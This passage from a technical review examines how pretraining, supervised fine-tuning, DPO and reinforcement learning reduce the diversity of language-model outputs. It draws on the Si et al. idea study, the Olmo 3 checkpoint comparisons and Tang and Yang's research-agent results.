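Preference training can broaden a generator if the reward favors directions the reference model rarely produces. With the same reference shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% and a β of 0.1, suppose the preference model scores the second direction 0.11 above the first and the two rare ones 0.18 above it. The optimum then makes all four equally common. The formula thus predicts concentration when the reward favors directions that are already common, or when the reward gaps are large relative to β. It doesn't apply to training by imitation, where *Fine-Tuning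 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity toward that of its target.

The derivation also treats each prompt separately, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026). If the preference model favors retrieval for medical questions and simulation for climate questions, the generator can become narrow on each topic but remain varied across topics. But all prompts share one set of parameters, so training on some can affect the outputs for others. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned models toward one side of disputes over cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. The favored side then dominated the models' answers to new questions, including questions about work and family, topics absent from the training data. However, their training signal was far more one-sided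 than a 60/40 split, and value judgments may transfer between topics more easily than research methods do.

The formula assumes that an idea's score doesn't depend on the other ideas, so it doesn't apply to a reward that is higher for ideas that differ from the others. Lanchantin and colleagues come closer to such a reward by choosing rare, high-quality outputs as the preferred examples in training.

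Finally, training may end long before the optimum. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early reduces the bias but cannot remove it, because the target remains skewed. In the experiments of Dierking and colleagues, the favored side became more dominant with more training steps and with a weaker KL penalty, as the theory predicts. A developer can use the formula to work out where a run is heading, but it is little help in predicting how far the run will get in a few hundred updates.

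### From outputs to research directions

The proofs cover single outputs, but a direction contains a huge number of possible texts. A direction's share at the optimum is its reference share times the average of exp(r/β) over the texts the reference model would write in that direction, divided by the same constant Z. If those texts all have the same score, the direction behaves like a single output, as in the examples above. Otherwise, the highest-scoring texts count for much more in the average than the rest.

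Suppose every idea in direction A scores 0.8. In direction B, nine ideas in ten score 0.5 and one in ten scores 1.0, for an average of 0.55. With equal reference shares and a β of 0.1, the optimal output is 56% A and 44% B. At a β of 0.05, B's share rises to 85%, although its average score is much lower than A's. A generator may therefore concentrate on the direction with the most appealing individual proposals, even if scientists prefer another direction on average. Several directions could also remain in the output at a small β if each contained a few texts with nearly the same top score.

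The formula for the KL-penalized optimum is proven. The amplification of majorities is also proven, provided the scores fit the raters' choices and the generator is flexible enough to reach the optimum. The calculations for GRPO are arithmetic under stated simplifications. It remains a conjecture that a research preference model consistently scores some whole research directions above others on the same topic, by margins large relative to β, and that ordinary training runs long enough for those margins to matter. The experiments behind these accounts used chat responses, mathematics problems, molecules, grid worlds and questions about cultural values. Scientists' preferences could produce much smaller score gaps between directions, especially if raters disagree more about individual proposals than about directions.

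## The study in which 4,000 generated ideas held about 200 distinct ones

The best-known evidence that idea generators repeat themselves comes from a study of a generator not trained on scientists' preferences. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested whether a language model could match experts at proposing research. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, and 79 to review ideas without knowing which came from a person. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the experts', with averages of 5.64 and 4.84 on a ten-point scale. The repetition appeared in the much larger pool from which the AI ideas came, which shows that a generator can keep repeating ideas that look novel individually.

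### How the pipeline worked

The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model that Anthropic released in June 2024, to generate ideas on seven topics. Each topic was about new prompting methods (ways to instruct a language model) for a goal such as reducing social bias, improving code or measuring a model's uncertainty. For each topic, the model searched a database of papers, collected up to 120 and scored them for relevance and interest. It then wrote 4,000 "seed ideas", short outlines with a problem, motivation, method and experiment plan.

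Si and colleagues tried to encourage variety. Half of the prompts included the titles and abstracts of ten papers, picked at random from the 20 that scored highest. The prompts also listed the titles of all earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. The model therefore repeated ideas even though the prompts varied and explicitly told it not to.

They then removed near-duplicates on each topic, using the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and a similarity threshold of 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, remained. The share of new ideas in each batch kept falling, and the total number of distinct ideas leveled off.

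Claude expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals, and checks for novelty and feasibility removed about 1%. The same model, separately prompted to choose the better of two proposals, then ranked the rest. To test this ranker, Si and colleagues rewrote 1,200 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, as proposals. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the ranker picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. It ranked the generated proposals in a five-round tournament, in which proposals with similar scores met and the winner of each match earned a point.

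The ranker did much worse on the study's own ideas. It matched the reviewers on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter only 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers agreed with one another 56.1% of the time, so they gave the ranker little consensus to match. The first author picked 49 AI ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were among the ranker's choices.

The ranker did not cause the repetition, because it ranked only ideas that had already passed the duplicate test and its judgments never fed back into the generator. The generator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had gone through general post-training but had not been trained on a research preference model, so a generator can repeat itself heavily without such training. The study does not identify the cause. Pretraining, general post-training, the same few worked examples in the prompts and the narrow topics could each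 have contributed.

### The discovery curve

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct directions found against the number of ideas sampled. It is steep at first, when almost every idea is new, and flattens as repeats become common. Its slope is the chance that the next idea opens a new direction. If direction i has probability p_i and the draws are independent, the expected slope after n ideas is

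Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

Each term is the chance that the first n draws all miss a direction and the next one hits it.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real generator, but the Good–Turing method estimates the slope from the sample alone. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which credits the method to a 1953 paper by Good, defines the estimate as the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If 12 of 200 sampled ideas belong to directions seen only once, the chance that the next idea opens a new direction is about 12/200, or 6%.

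A direction with probability p appears exactly once in n + 1 draws with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)^n, because its one appearance can fall at any of n + 1 positions. Dividing by n + 1 leaves p(1 − p)^n, which is that direction's contribution to the slope after n draws. *Forking* (2026) states the resulting identity, which holds on average for any fixed prompt, however uneven the probabilities are. A sample of 200 ideas therefore gives an estimate of the slope after 199 ideas rather than 200, but the difference is negligible.

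At 6%, ten more ideas have a 46% chance of including at least one new direction. Another 200 would add at most about 12 on average, because the slope can only fall as the generator uses up its directions. The estimate is rough, because chance alone could easily turn a true 6% into 4% or 8%. Like the effective number of directions, it also depends on the labeling. If a reader mistakes four reworded ideas for new directions, the estimate rises from 6% to 8%. The estimate also assumes independent draws, which doesn't hold in this study because the generator sees its earlier titles.

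The 5% of ideas that were distinct in the 2024 study is an average over the whole run. The rate of new ideas was falling, so by the end it must have been below 5%. The 5% is also not a Good–Turing estimate, because it counts the first appearance of every idea, including those the model went on to repeat hundreds of times.

The total of 200 also doesn't show how many directions the generator had left. Two hypothetical generators could each produce about 200 distinct ideas in 4,000 attempts. Generator A has 200 equally likely directions. Generator B spreads 97.5% of its output evenly over 100 common directions and the other 2.5% evenly over 1,000 rare ones.

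| Ideas sampled | A: directions found | A: chance the next is new | B: directions found | B: chance the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 127 | 37% | 91 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 199 | 0.7% | 125 | 2.4% |
| 4,000 | 200 | under 0.001% | 195 | 2.3% |

After 4,000 ideas, both generators have produced about 200 directions, and both curves would look nearly flat. Generator A has no new directions left, while Generator B still has about 900 unseen ones and produces a new one roughly every 44 ideas. The Good–Turing estimate distinguishes them because B's sample would contain about 90 directions seen only once and A's almost none.

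Forecasting further ahead also requires the number of directions seen twice, three times and so on. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of the estimate to predict, from the counts in 100,000 queries to a language model, how many new items would appear in 10 million more queries.

### How much the figure depends on the setup

Si and colleagues chose the similarity threshold of 0.8 by reading pairs of ideas. Three of their example pairs, all on the topic of uncertainty, show how hard the choice is. "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" both break a question into ever smaller parts and combine the model's confidence in each. They count as duplicates, with a similarity of 0.81. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both have the model consider several possibilities at once and derive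 its uncertainty from them. Many readers would call these the same direction, but their similarity is 0.77, so they count as distinct. A third pair, at 0.70, has less in common. On this evidence, there may be fewer than 200 distinct directions.

The counting rule can also err the other way and count too few distinct ideas. It compares each idea with all earlier ones, including those already marked as duplicates. If B resembles A and C resembles B, then C counts as a duplicate even if it has little in common with A. A long run of small variations could therefore end in a very different idea that still counts as a duplicate, and this risk grows with the size of the pool. It is unclear which error is larger.

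A threshold of 0.8 also means something different for each embedding model. *HindSight* (2026) used SPECTER2, a model trained on citation links, and found that texts on AI and machine learning had similarities of 0.91 to 0.98, so it set its threshold at 0.96. At 0.8, nearly every idea would have matched the first one, and any generator would have appeared to produce only one idea. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) uses the same MiniLM model as Si and colleagues, but treats an idea as similar to an existing paper at anything above 0.5. Although that threshold is meant to detect unoriginal ideas, it shows how little agreement there is on what "similar" means.

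The number of distinct ideas can differ by more than an order of magnitude on a different task. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) asked GPT-4 for new products that college students could buy for less than $50. They generated about 1,200 ideas per session and estimated the total number available with a method ecologists use to count fish, which involves marking the fish they catch, releasing them and seeing how often they catch marked fish again. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, they estimated about 3,700 unique ideas for a basic prompt. The estimate rose to 4,700 when the prompt had the model list short ideas, make them bolder and more different, and then describe them.

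These totals are around twenty times the 200 that Si and colleagues counted, but the comparison is weak evidence about the two models because the embedding model, prompt and topic all differed, and these totals are extrapolated rather than counted. Meincke and colleagues warn that other thresholds and similarity measures would give different results.

The effect of the prompt is easier to isolate, because Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, kept the product task and the model, GPT-4o, fixed and changed only how they asked for ideas. The mean pairwise distance between ideas was 0.679 when the model wrote many in one session, 0.452 when each came from a separate session, and 0.757 when the prompts included random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. For human ideas, it was 0.773. Having the model revise each idea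 twice to make it bolder reduced the distance to 0.575, partly because the model added a scent to many of the products.

This range is wider than the one they found between models under a basic prompt, from 0.495 for o3-mini to 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from personas. The first ideas generated with personas covered slightly more combinations of categories than people's first ideas did. The 5% figure therefore applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one particular prompt. Even rerunning the same pipeline can give a different total. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) used a cheaper version and produced 138 unique ideas per topic.

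The narrow topics may account for part of the repetition too. The number of ways to make a model express its uncertainty by changing the prompt is limited, and 4,000 ideas from experts would also contain many repeats. The study had no human set of that size, only 49 ideas spread over seven topics, with as few as four on some. The experts spent an average of 5.5 hours on each idea, so writing 4,000 on one topic would take them 22,000 hours.

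Later work has made fairer comparisons. *IdeaTaste* (2026) matches the number of AI proposals to the number of human papers, and *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) finds that language models still cover a narrower range than published papers. The closest evidence to a pair of discovery curves comes from essays. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Moon and colleagues found that each additional AI essay contributed fewer new ideas than each additional human essay, and that the gap widened as the collections grew. This suggests that sample size alone does not explain the repetition, although essays differ greatly from research proposals.

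### One idea for each of many researchers

If many scientists each ask the same generator for one idea, the differences between the scientists could make the ideas varied. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small pilot of this kind in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*. They gave Claude Haiku a biography and a list of publication titles for each of 24 researchers, eight each from efficient AI, medical AI and video understanding, and the model proposed one research direction per person. At a threshold of 0.8, the 24 ideas formed 22 groups, and the mean similarity between ideas was 0.316.

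The two repeated groups were pairs of researchers, and the ideas in both pairs were about measuring uncertainty in the analysis of clinical images. A reader might reasonably count all four as one direction, which would leave 21 directions. Xu and colleagues attribute the repetition to the thin profiles, which led the model to suggest a popular theme to people whose expertise partly overlapped.

The pilot's 22 distinct ideas out of 24 are compatible with the larger study's 200 out of 4,000. A generator with 200 equally likely directions would produce, on average, between 22 and 23 distinct ideas in 24 draws. The pilot is too small to show that personal profiles prevent repetition, but it does show that two people in a group of two dozen can receive the same idea even when each person's prompt is different.

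In a larger test with 95 researchers, Xu and colleagues measured how similar each idea was to its closest match among the ideas given to others. With thin profiles and one idea per person, the average similarity was 0.704. Writing detailed profiles, generating several candidates and giving each person the best-fitting one reduced it to 0.663. Taking the whole group into account, by also penalizing candidates that resembled ideas already given to someone else, reduced it further to 0.608. A language model scored the ideas as fitting their recipients almost as well as before.

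### Whether a larger pool reaches what people think of

Terwiesch and colleagues tested directly whether a larger pool covers more of what people think of. They took 200 product ideas that business students had written in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and measured the cosine distance from each to the closest idea in a pool generated by GPT-4o. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of leveling off. For the human idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

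Terwiesch and colleagues describe this as approaching human-level coverage, which seems generous. A distance of 0.478 is a similarity of about 0.52, well below the 0.8 at which the 2024 product study treated ideas as identical. If every tenfold increase in the pool lowered the average distance by the same 0.068, reaching that threshold, a distance of 0.2, would take more than ten million ideas. This extrapolation is crude, and an AI idea can be close enough to be useful without being a near-duplicate. A better baseline would be the distance between these ideas and those of a second group of students.

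The ideas that the model misses may also be less valuable. When the same 200 human ideas were compared with GPT-4's, the human ideas least similar to any AI idea tended to attract less interest from potential buyers, and people did not rate them as significantly more novel. Low demand is a good reason to drop an idea for a consumer product, but a weaker one in research, where a direction that few scientists favor at first may still turn out to be correct.

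## Which training stage removes diversity from a language model

The repetition in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4,000 ideas could have come from pretraining or any later stage. Telling the stages apart requires checkpoints of the same model before and after each one. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF with a β of 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries per model and scored their variety in wording, meaning and logical content. RLHF substantially reduced diversity among summaries of the same post. Diversity across summaries of different posts fell less, and only on some of the measures.

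This result made RLHF the main suspected cause, but it has two limits. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity on a second task, general instruction following. The comparison also started from the supervised model, so it could not show how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) followed a series of models through the whole pipeline and reported that the supervised and reward-based stages had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of finished outputs.

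### Three training lines from one base model

The most detailed comparison of training stages so far is the study of Olmo 3 by Karouzos and colleagues. Olmo 3's developers released its training data and a checkpoint from every stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, including the base model and twelve models derived from it through three lines of training.

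The Think line produces a model that reasons before it answers. Its supervised stage used about 2.3 million worked examples written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The next stages were DPO on about 200,000 pairs and then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.

The Instruct line produces a model that answers directly. It has the same three stages, but its supervised fine-tuning starts from the Think model's supervised checkpoint instead of the base model. This stage adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. A GPT model also judged some of the line's roughly 260,000 DPO pairs.

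The third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six variants differ in their rewards (for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mix) and in training length.

The reinforcement learning in all three lines uses verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer, for example by running a program's tests. The DPO stage is therefore the study's only preference optimization.

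Each model answered prompts from 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions on contested topics. Most tasks had 500 prompts, with 16 answers to each. Karouzos and colleagues deleted the reasoning traces before measuring anything, so their figures describe only the final answers. Their main measure is the mean pairwise distance between embeddings.

### How much each stage removed

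The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The mean distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, out of a possible 16. Sampling temperature does not explain the gap. Olmo's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, but using 0.6 for every model reduced the base model's distance by only 11%.

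These figures suggest that preference optimization is not the only cause. The largest loss came at supervised fine-tuning, which involves no preferences. The loss from DPO also varied, from 4 points in one line to 23 in the other.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's early loss to its data, since two related teacher models produce similar text and a student model that imitates them learns little else. The Instruct line offers some support. Its supervised stage started from the narrowed Think model and raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level, even though the same training method had reduced diversity in the Think line. However, the two datasets differ in more than the number of sources. The Instruct data also dropped the reasoning traces and added examples of calling software functions, and no experiment varied only the number of teachers.

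The averages hide large differences between tasks, as this selection shows.

| Task | Think: supervised | Think: DPO | Instruct: supervised | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story writing (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | −37 | −44 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −13 | −8 | −48 |
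| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | −9 | −63 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | −39 | +21 |

On stories and contested topics, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss in both model lines. On CRUXEval and TruthfulQA, the Instruct model kept nearly all of the base model's diversity until DPO, which removed about half of it or more. DPO can therefore greatly reduce diversity when earlier stages have not already done so. On GSM8K, however, DPO increased diversity, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37 points.

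The loss is hard to attribute to any one stage because each stage can only remove diversity that earlier stages left. The Think model had little diversity left by the time of DPO, which removed about a tenth of what remained, compared with more than a third for Instruct. The two lines lost different amounts at each stage but ended at a similar level. The figures therefore show when the diversity disappeared, but not whether it would have survived if the developers had skipped that stage.

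Some of the diversity lost in supervised fine-tuning may also be an indirect effect of reward training. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and if that narrowed its range of answers, a model trained to imitate them would have a narrower range too. The study cannot test this, but it matters for idea generators because developers may fine-tune them on text from other post-trained models.

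### Why the 93% for reinforcement learning is a weak defense

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to diversity. Its rewards were verifiable, so the result does not show what a reward based on people's preferences would do. Most of the RL-Zero models also changed little. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language model acting as judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's.

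In some cases where RL-Zero had a large effect, some measures of diversity fell. The variant with longer training on code solved about two-thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, while the base model solved less than a fifth. The distance between all of its programs was slightly higher than the base model's (0.44 against 0.41), but the distance between correct programs was lower (0.07 against 0.12). A comparison of the programs' structure showed almost no difference, so it is unclear whether the programs' methods had become less varied. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, three of the six variants kept only about half of the base model's diversity.

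Dierking and colleagues compared methods more directly by training models to favor one side of disputes over cultural values, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF. The favored side came to dominate under all three, and supervised fine-tuning needed only a small fraction of one pass through the data to reach that point. The models also became worse at giving the other side when asked, although extra training in recognizing which answer fits which view restored much of this ability. These results show that a one-sided signal can narrow a model even without preference optimization. They cannot be used to rank the methods, because there is no common scale for how strongly each one trains the model toward a side.

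### Varied wording, similar meaning

In the Olmo study, stories became more alike in content but more varied in wording, as did responses on other tasks. From the base model to the final Think model, the distance between embeddings fell on all 15 tasks, while the wording score rose on ten. On contested topics, the distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09 and the wording score rose from 0.24 to 0.74. Both scores fell on some tasks, including algebra and two of the programming tasks.

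As a third measure, Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A score of 0 means that the answers all imply one another, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. On contested topics, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers therefore still contradicted one another somewhat, even though their embeddings were nearly identical. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real range of positions or incoherence. Similarly, two research proposals with opposite hypotheses may have very similar embeddings.

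A model that reasons first might also give similar answers because its written reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning trace, so they had to answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss lies in the model's parameters rather than in the format of its answers.

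The measurements support this for most tasks but not for summarization. Without the trace, the final Think model's distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, from 0.09 to 0.22 on one set of news articles and from 0.09 to 0.17 on another. On the other twelve tasks, it averaged 0.118 with or without the trace. The recovered variety in summaries was not obviously useful, because quality also fell. On the first set of news articles, the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary 98% of the time with the trace and 50% without it. The models had also never learned to answer with an empty trace, so some of the new variety may come from the unfamiliar conditions.

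### Whether only the wrong answers disappear

Part of a base model's variety consists of errors, so someone could accept all of these figures and still argue that post-training removed nothing of value.

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance between all 16 answers and then between only the correct ones. Any loss of diversity that comes only from removing errors should disappear in the second measurement. The table gives the results of this method for the final Instruct model. On GSM8K, for example, the distance fell by 0.094 among all answers and by 0.061 among correct ones, so 65% of the loss remains when errors are excluded.

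| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers only, base → Instruct | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programming exercises (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
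| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming exercises (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The defense is nearly right about HumanEval and mostly wrong about the other tasks. Karouzos and colleagues give broadly similar shares for five of the tasks, but they put the real narrowing on MBPP at 38%. Their distances imply 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think, so 38% looks like the share due to removed errors. Program structure also suggests more real narrowing on MBPP than on HumanEval. Among correct programs, structural distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct on MBPP, but stayed at 0.59 on HumanEval.

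The method can measure diversity only on questions that a model answered correctly at least twice. The base model's figure therefore leaves out some harder problems that Instruct's figure includes. If harder problems allow more varied solutions, comparing the two models on the same problems would show a larger loss of diversity.

The narrowing makes a majority vote over 16 answers less useful, because voting helps only if the answers do not all share the same mistakes. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but it raised Think's by just 0.4 points from 93%. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison is between two models with the same accuracy. On algebra, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning trace both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as far apart, and voting raised its score by 15 points,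 compared with 7 for the Think model.

Narrowing can also lower accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy.

### More usable outputs and more repetition among them

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) extend the defense in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They argue that variety among unusable outputs is worthless, and that a fair measure should count how many different usable outputs a user gets from a fixed number of attempts. They call this measure effective semantic diversity.

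They tested it on programs, where software can check both quality and sameness. They made 108 open-ended prompts from competition problems, each describing the input a function will receive but leaving the function's purpose to the model. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counts as valid if it runs and returns a result on every test input, and two programs count as the same if their results are identical on every input. This is a much better test of meaning than comparing embeddings, because rewording a program doesn't change what it computes.

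Shypula and colleagues compared models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families at different stages of post-training. Preference-tuned models were less diverse than models with supervised fine-tuning alone by embedding distance (1.86 standard deviations), but more diverse by effective diversity (0.77 standard deviations). When the comparison included only valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more, by 1.31 standard deviations. Their effective diversity was still higher because the increase in valid programs outweighed the increase in repetition.

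Preference tuning can increase the number of distinct programs a model writes while lowering their share of its valid programs. Suppose that in 32 attempts a supervised model writes 10 valid programs, 9 of which do different things, and a preference-tuned model writes 24, of which 15 do different things. The preference-tuned model writes six more distinct programs, but their share of its valid programs is 63%, compared with 90% for the supervised model.

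The pairwise version of the measure favors reliable models more than the version in this example does. It compares programs two at a time and counts a valid program and a failed one as different. A model that wrote 16 copies of one valid program and 16 failures would score 52% of the maximum. Some of the gain from preference tuning could therefore reflect only a higher rate of valid programs.

Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern in 100 story-writing prompts, where GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity. Preference-tuned models wrote stories that were more alike, but they scored higher on diversity when it was weighted by quality. This result depends heavily on the judge, because higher quality scores can raise the weighted diversity score even if the stories are no more varied.

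The advantage may also depend on the small number of attempts. Suppose a supervised generator produces usable ideas 30% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 directions, and a preference-tuned one produces them 75% of the time, spread evenly over 100. After 32 attempts, the preference-tuned generator's usable ideas cover about 21 directions and the supervised generator's cover about 10. Both cover about the same number after 320 attempts. After 1,000, the preference-tuned generator has covered all 100 of its directions, while the supervised one has covered about 260 and is still adding more. Preference tuning could therefore help a scientist who wants a few dozen ideas but harm a laboratory that collects thousands and filters them.

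### Models that are more varied than people

All of these comparisons use an earlier checkpoint as the baseline, so they don't show how much variety a model ought to have. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses people as the baseline. It measures the expected similarity between two answers to the same prompt and divides the model's value by the human value. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than people, a fault the paper calls over-dispersion.

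Suppose scientists' ideas on a topic fall into four directions with shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Two of their ideas share a direction with probability 0.42. For a generator that splits its ideas 90/10 between two of the directions, the probability is 0.82, and its ratio to the scientists' probability is about 2. For a generator that proposes all four equally often, the probability is 0.25 and the ratio is 0.6. The second generator is over-dispersed because it proposes the rarer directions more often than scientists do.

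Both faults appeared in four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were much more uniform than the public's. On programming problems, where the paper compared the structure of the models' programs with that of human solutions, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. General post-training therefore doesn't always leave a model less varied than people, and the same model can be too uniform on one task and too varied on another.

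Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from both sides. The paper explains this with a bound. Let p be the distribution of human answers, q the model's, and C the expected similarity between two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q).

The proof treats two answers as one draw from a distribution of pairs. Because similarity lies between 0 and 1, its average can differ between human pairs and model pairs by at most the total variation distance between their distributions. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pair distributions. This divergence is twice the divergence for single answers, KL(p ‖ q), so the gap in average similarity is at most the square root of KL(p ‖ q). Supervised fine-tuning reduces KL(p ‖ q), so with enough data the gap must close.

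The bound is much less useful for long texts. The gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when the divergence is below 1. A 300-token research idea with a mismatch of only 0.01 per token has a divergence of 3. For long texts, the experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but they covered only survey answers and code.

The finding helps explain the Olmo results. If supervised fine-tuning moves a model's diversity toward that of its training examples, then examples from two similar teachers should reduce it and a broader mix of sources should increase it again, as happened in the Think and Instruct lines. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning an idea generator on research by many different scientists could increase its range. However, the theorem assumes that the model and the people respond to the same prompt, and a corpus of papers seldom contains many independent answers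 to one question.

### From these tasks to research ideas

None of these experiments asked a model for research ideas. Story writing and contested topics are perhaps the closest tasks, because they have no single correct answer. Think and Instruct both kept 37% of the base model's diversity on story writing and 22% on contested topics. But unlike a research idea, a story can't be tested by experiment, and most of the tasks with checkable answers leave less room for different approaches than an open research topic does.

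To show that the Olmo result holds for research ideas, someone would have to find a similar loss when successive checkpoints of one model propose ideas for the same topics and readers sort those ideas into directions. The Olmo figures also don't show whether variety across topics falls. Whether the missing ideas were any good is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because there is no quick test of a research idea's quality. A preference model for research ideas would not be a fair test if training had used it as the reward, because the generator would have learned to produce ideas that score well on it.

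The small effect of DPO on the Think model is also a reason for caution about any result from training on a research reward. A developer who starts from an ordinary chat model may likewise see only a small further loss of diversity, because general post-training has left little to remove.

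## Ideas from AI research agents compared with human papers

The comparisons of training stages used stories, programs and mathematics problems, so they don't show how narrow a finished model's research ideas are. Tang and Yang (2026) examined this in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They studied AI research agents, which are programs that use a language model to read papers, draft a proposal and revise it. They collected 219,655 ideas from these agents and compared them with published papers from the same research areas.

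### How the agents produced the ideas

Tang and Yang divided 12 fields, from medicine to sociology, into research areas by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work. They gave less weight to references that appear in many areas. They kept 155 areas, such as lithium-ion batteries, supply chains and pancreatic cancer, and drew 11,520 seed sets from them. Each set has one paper from 2020–2025 and four related papers from the same area.

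An agent received the titles and abstracts of the five seed papers and returned one idea. The study compared five frameworks, or ways of organizing the agent's work:

- Zero-shot asks the model once for an idea.
- AI Scientist has the model criticize and revise its idea over five rounds.
- ResearchAgent develops a problem, a method and an experiment in turn, and scores the drafts at each stage.
- Agent Laboratory stages a dialogue between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student".
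- Co-Scientist generates competing hypotheses, ranks them in a tournament and merges the results into one proposal.

Every framework except zero-shot could search for more papers, but only among those already available at the time. The instructions in every framework called for novelty, and those in Agent Laboratory called for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Four open-weight models with 8 to 35 billion parameters ran in each framework on every seed set. GPT-5.4 ran only on a sample of seed sets from 2022, accounting for 2,400 of the 232,800 runs.

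Proposals and published abstracts differ in style, which could make their embeddings differ even when their content is similar. Tang and Yang therefore used a single model, Gemma-4-31B, to extract the research question and method from every idea and paper, and embedded only those. This is a sensible precaution, although using one extractor may also make the texts more alike than they were.

### Breadth, distance and coverage

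The study's main measure, breadth, is the mean pairwise cosine distance between the ideas in a research area, averaged over areas. For the human baseline, Tang and Yang drew one seed paper for each AI idea, so the two sets were the same size. Breadth was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for the human papers. The AI ideas were less varied in 11 of the 12 fields and slightly more varied, by 0.008, in mathematics.

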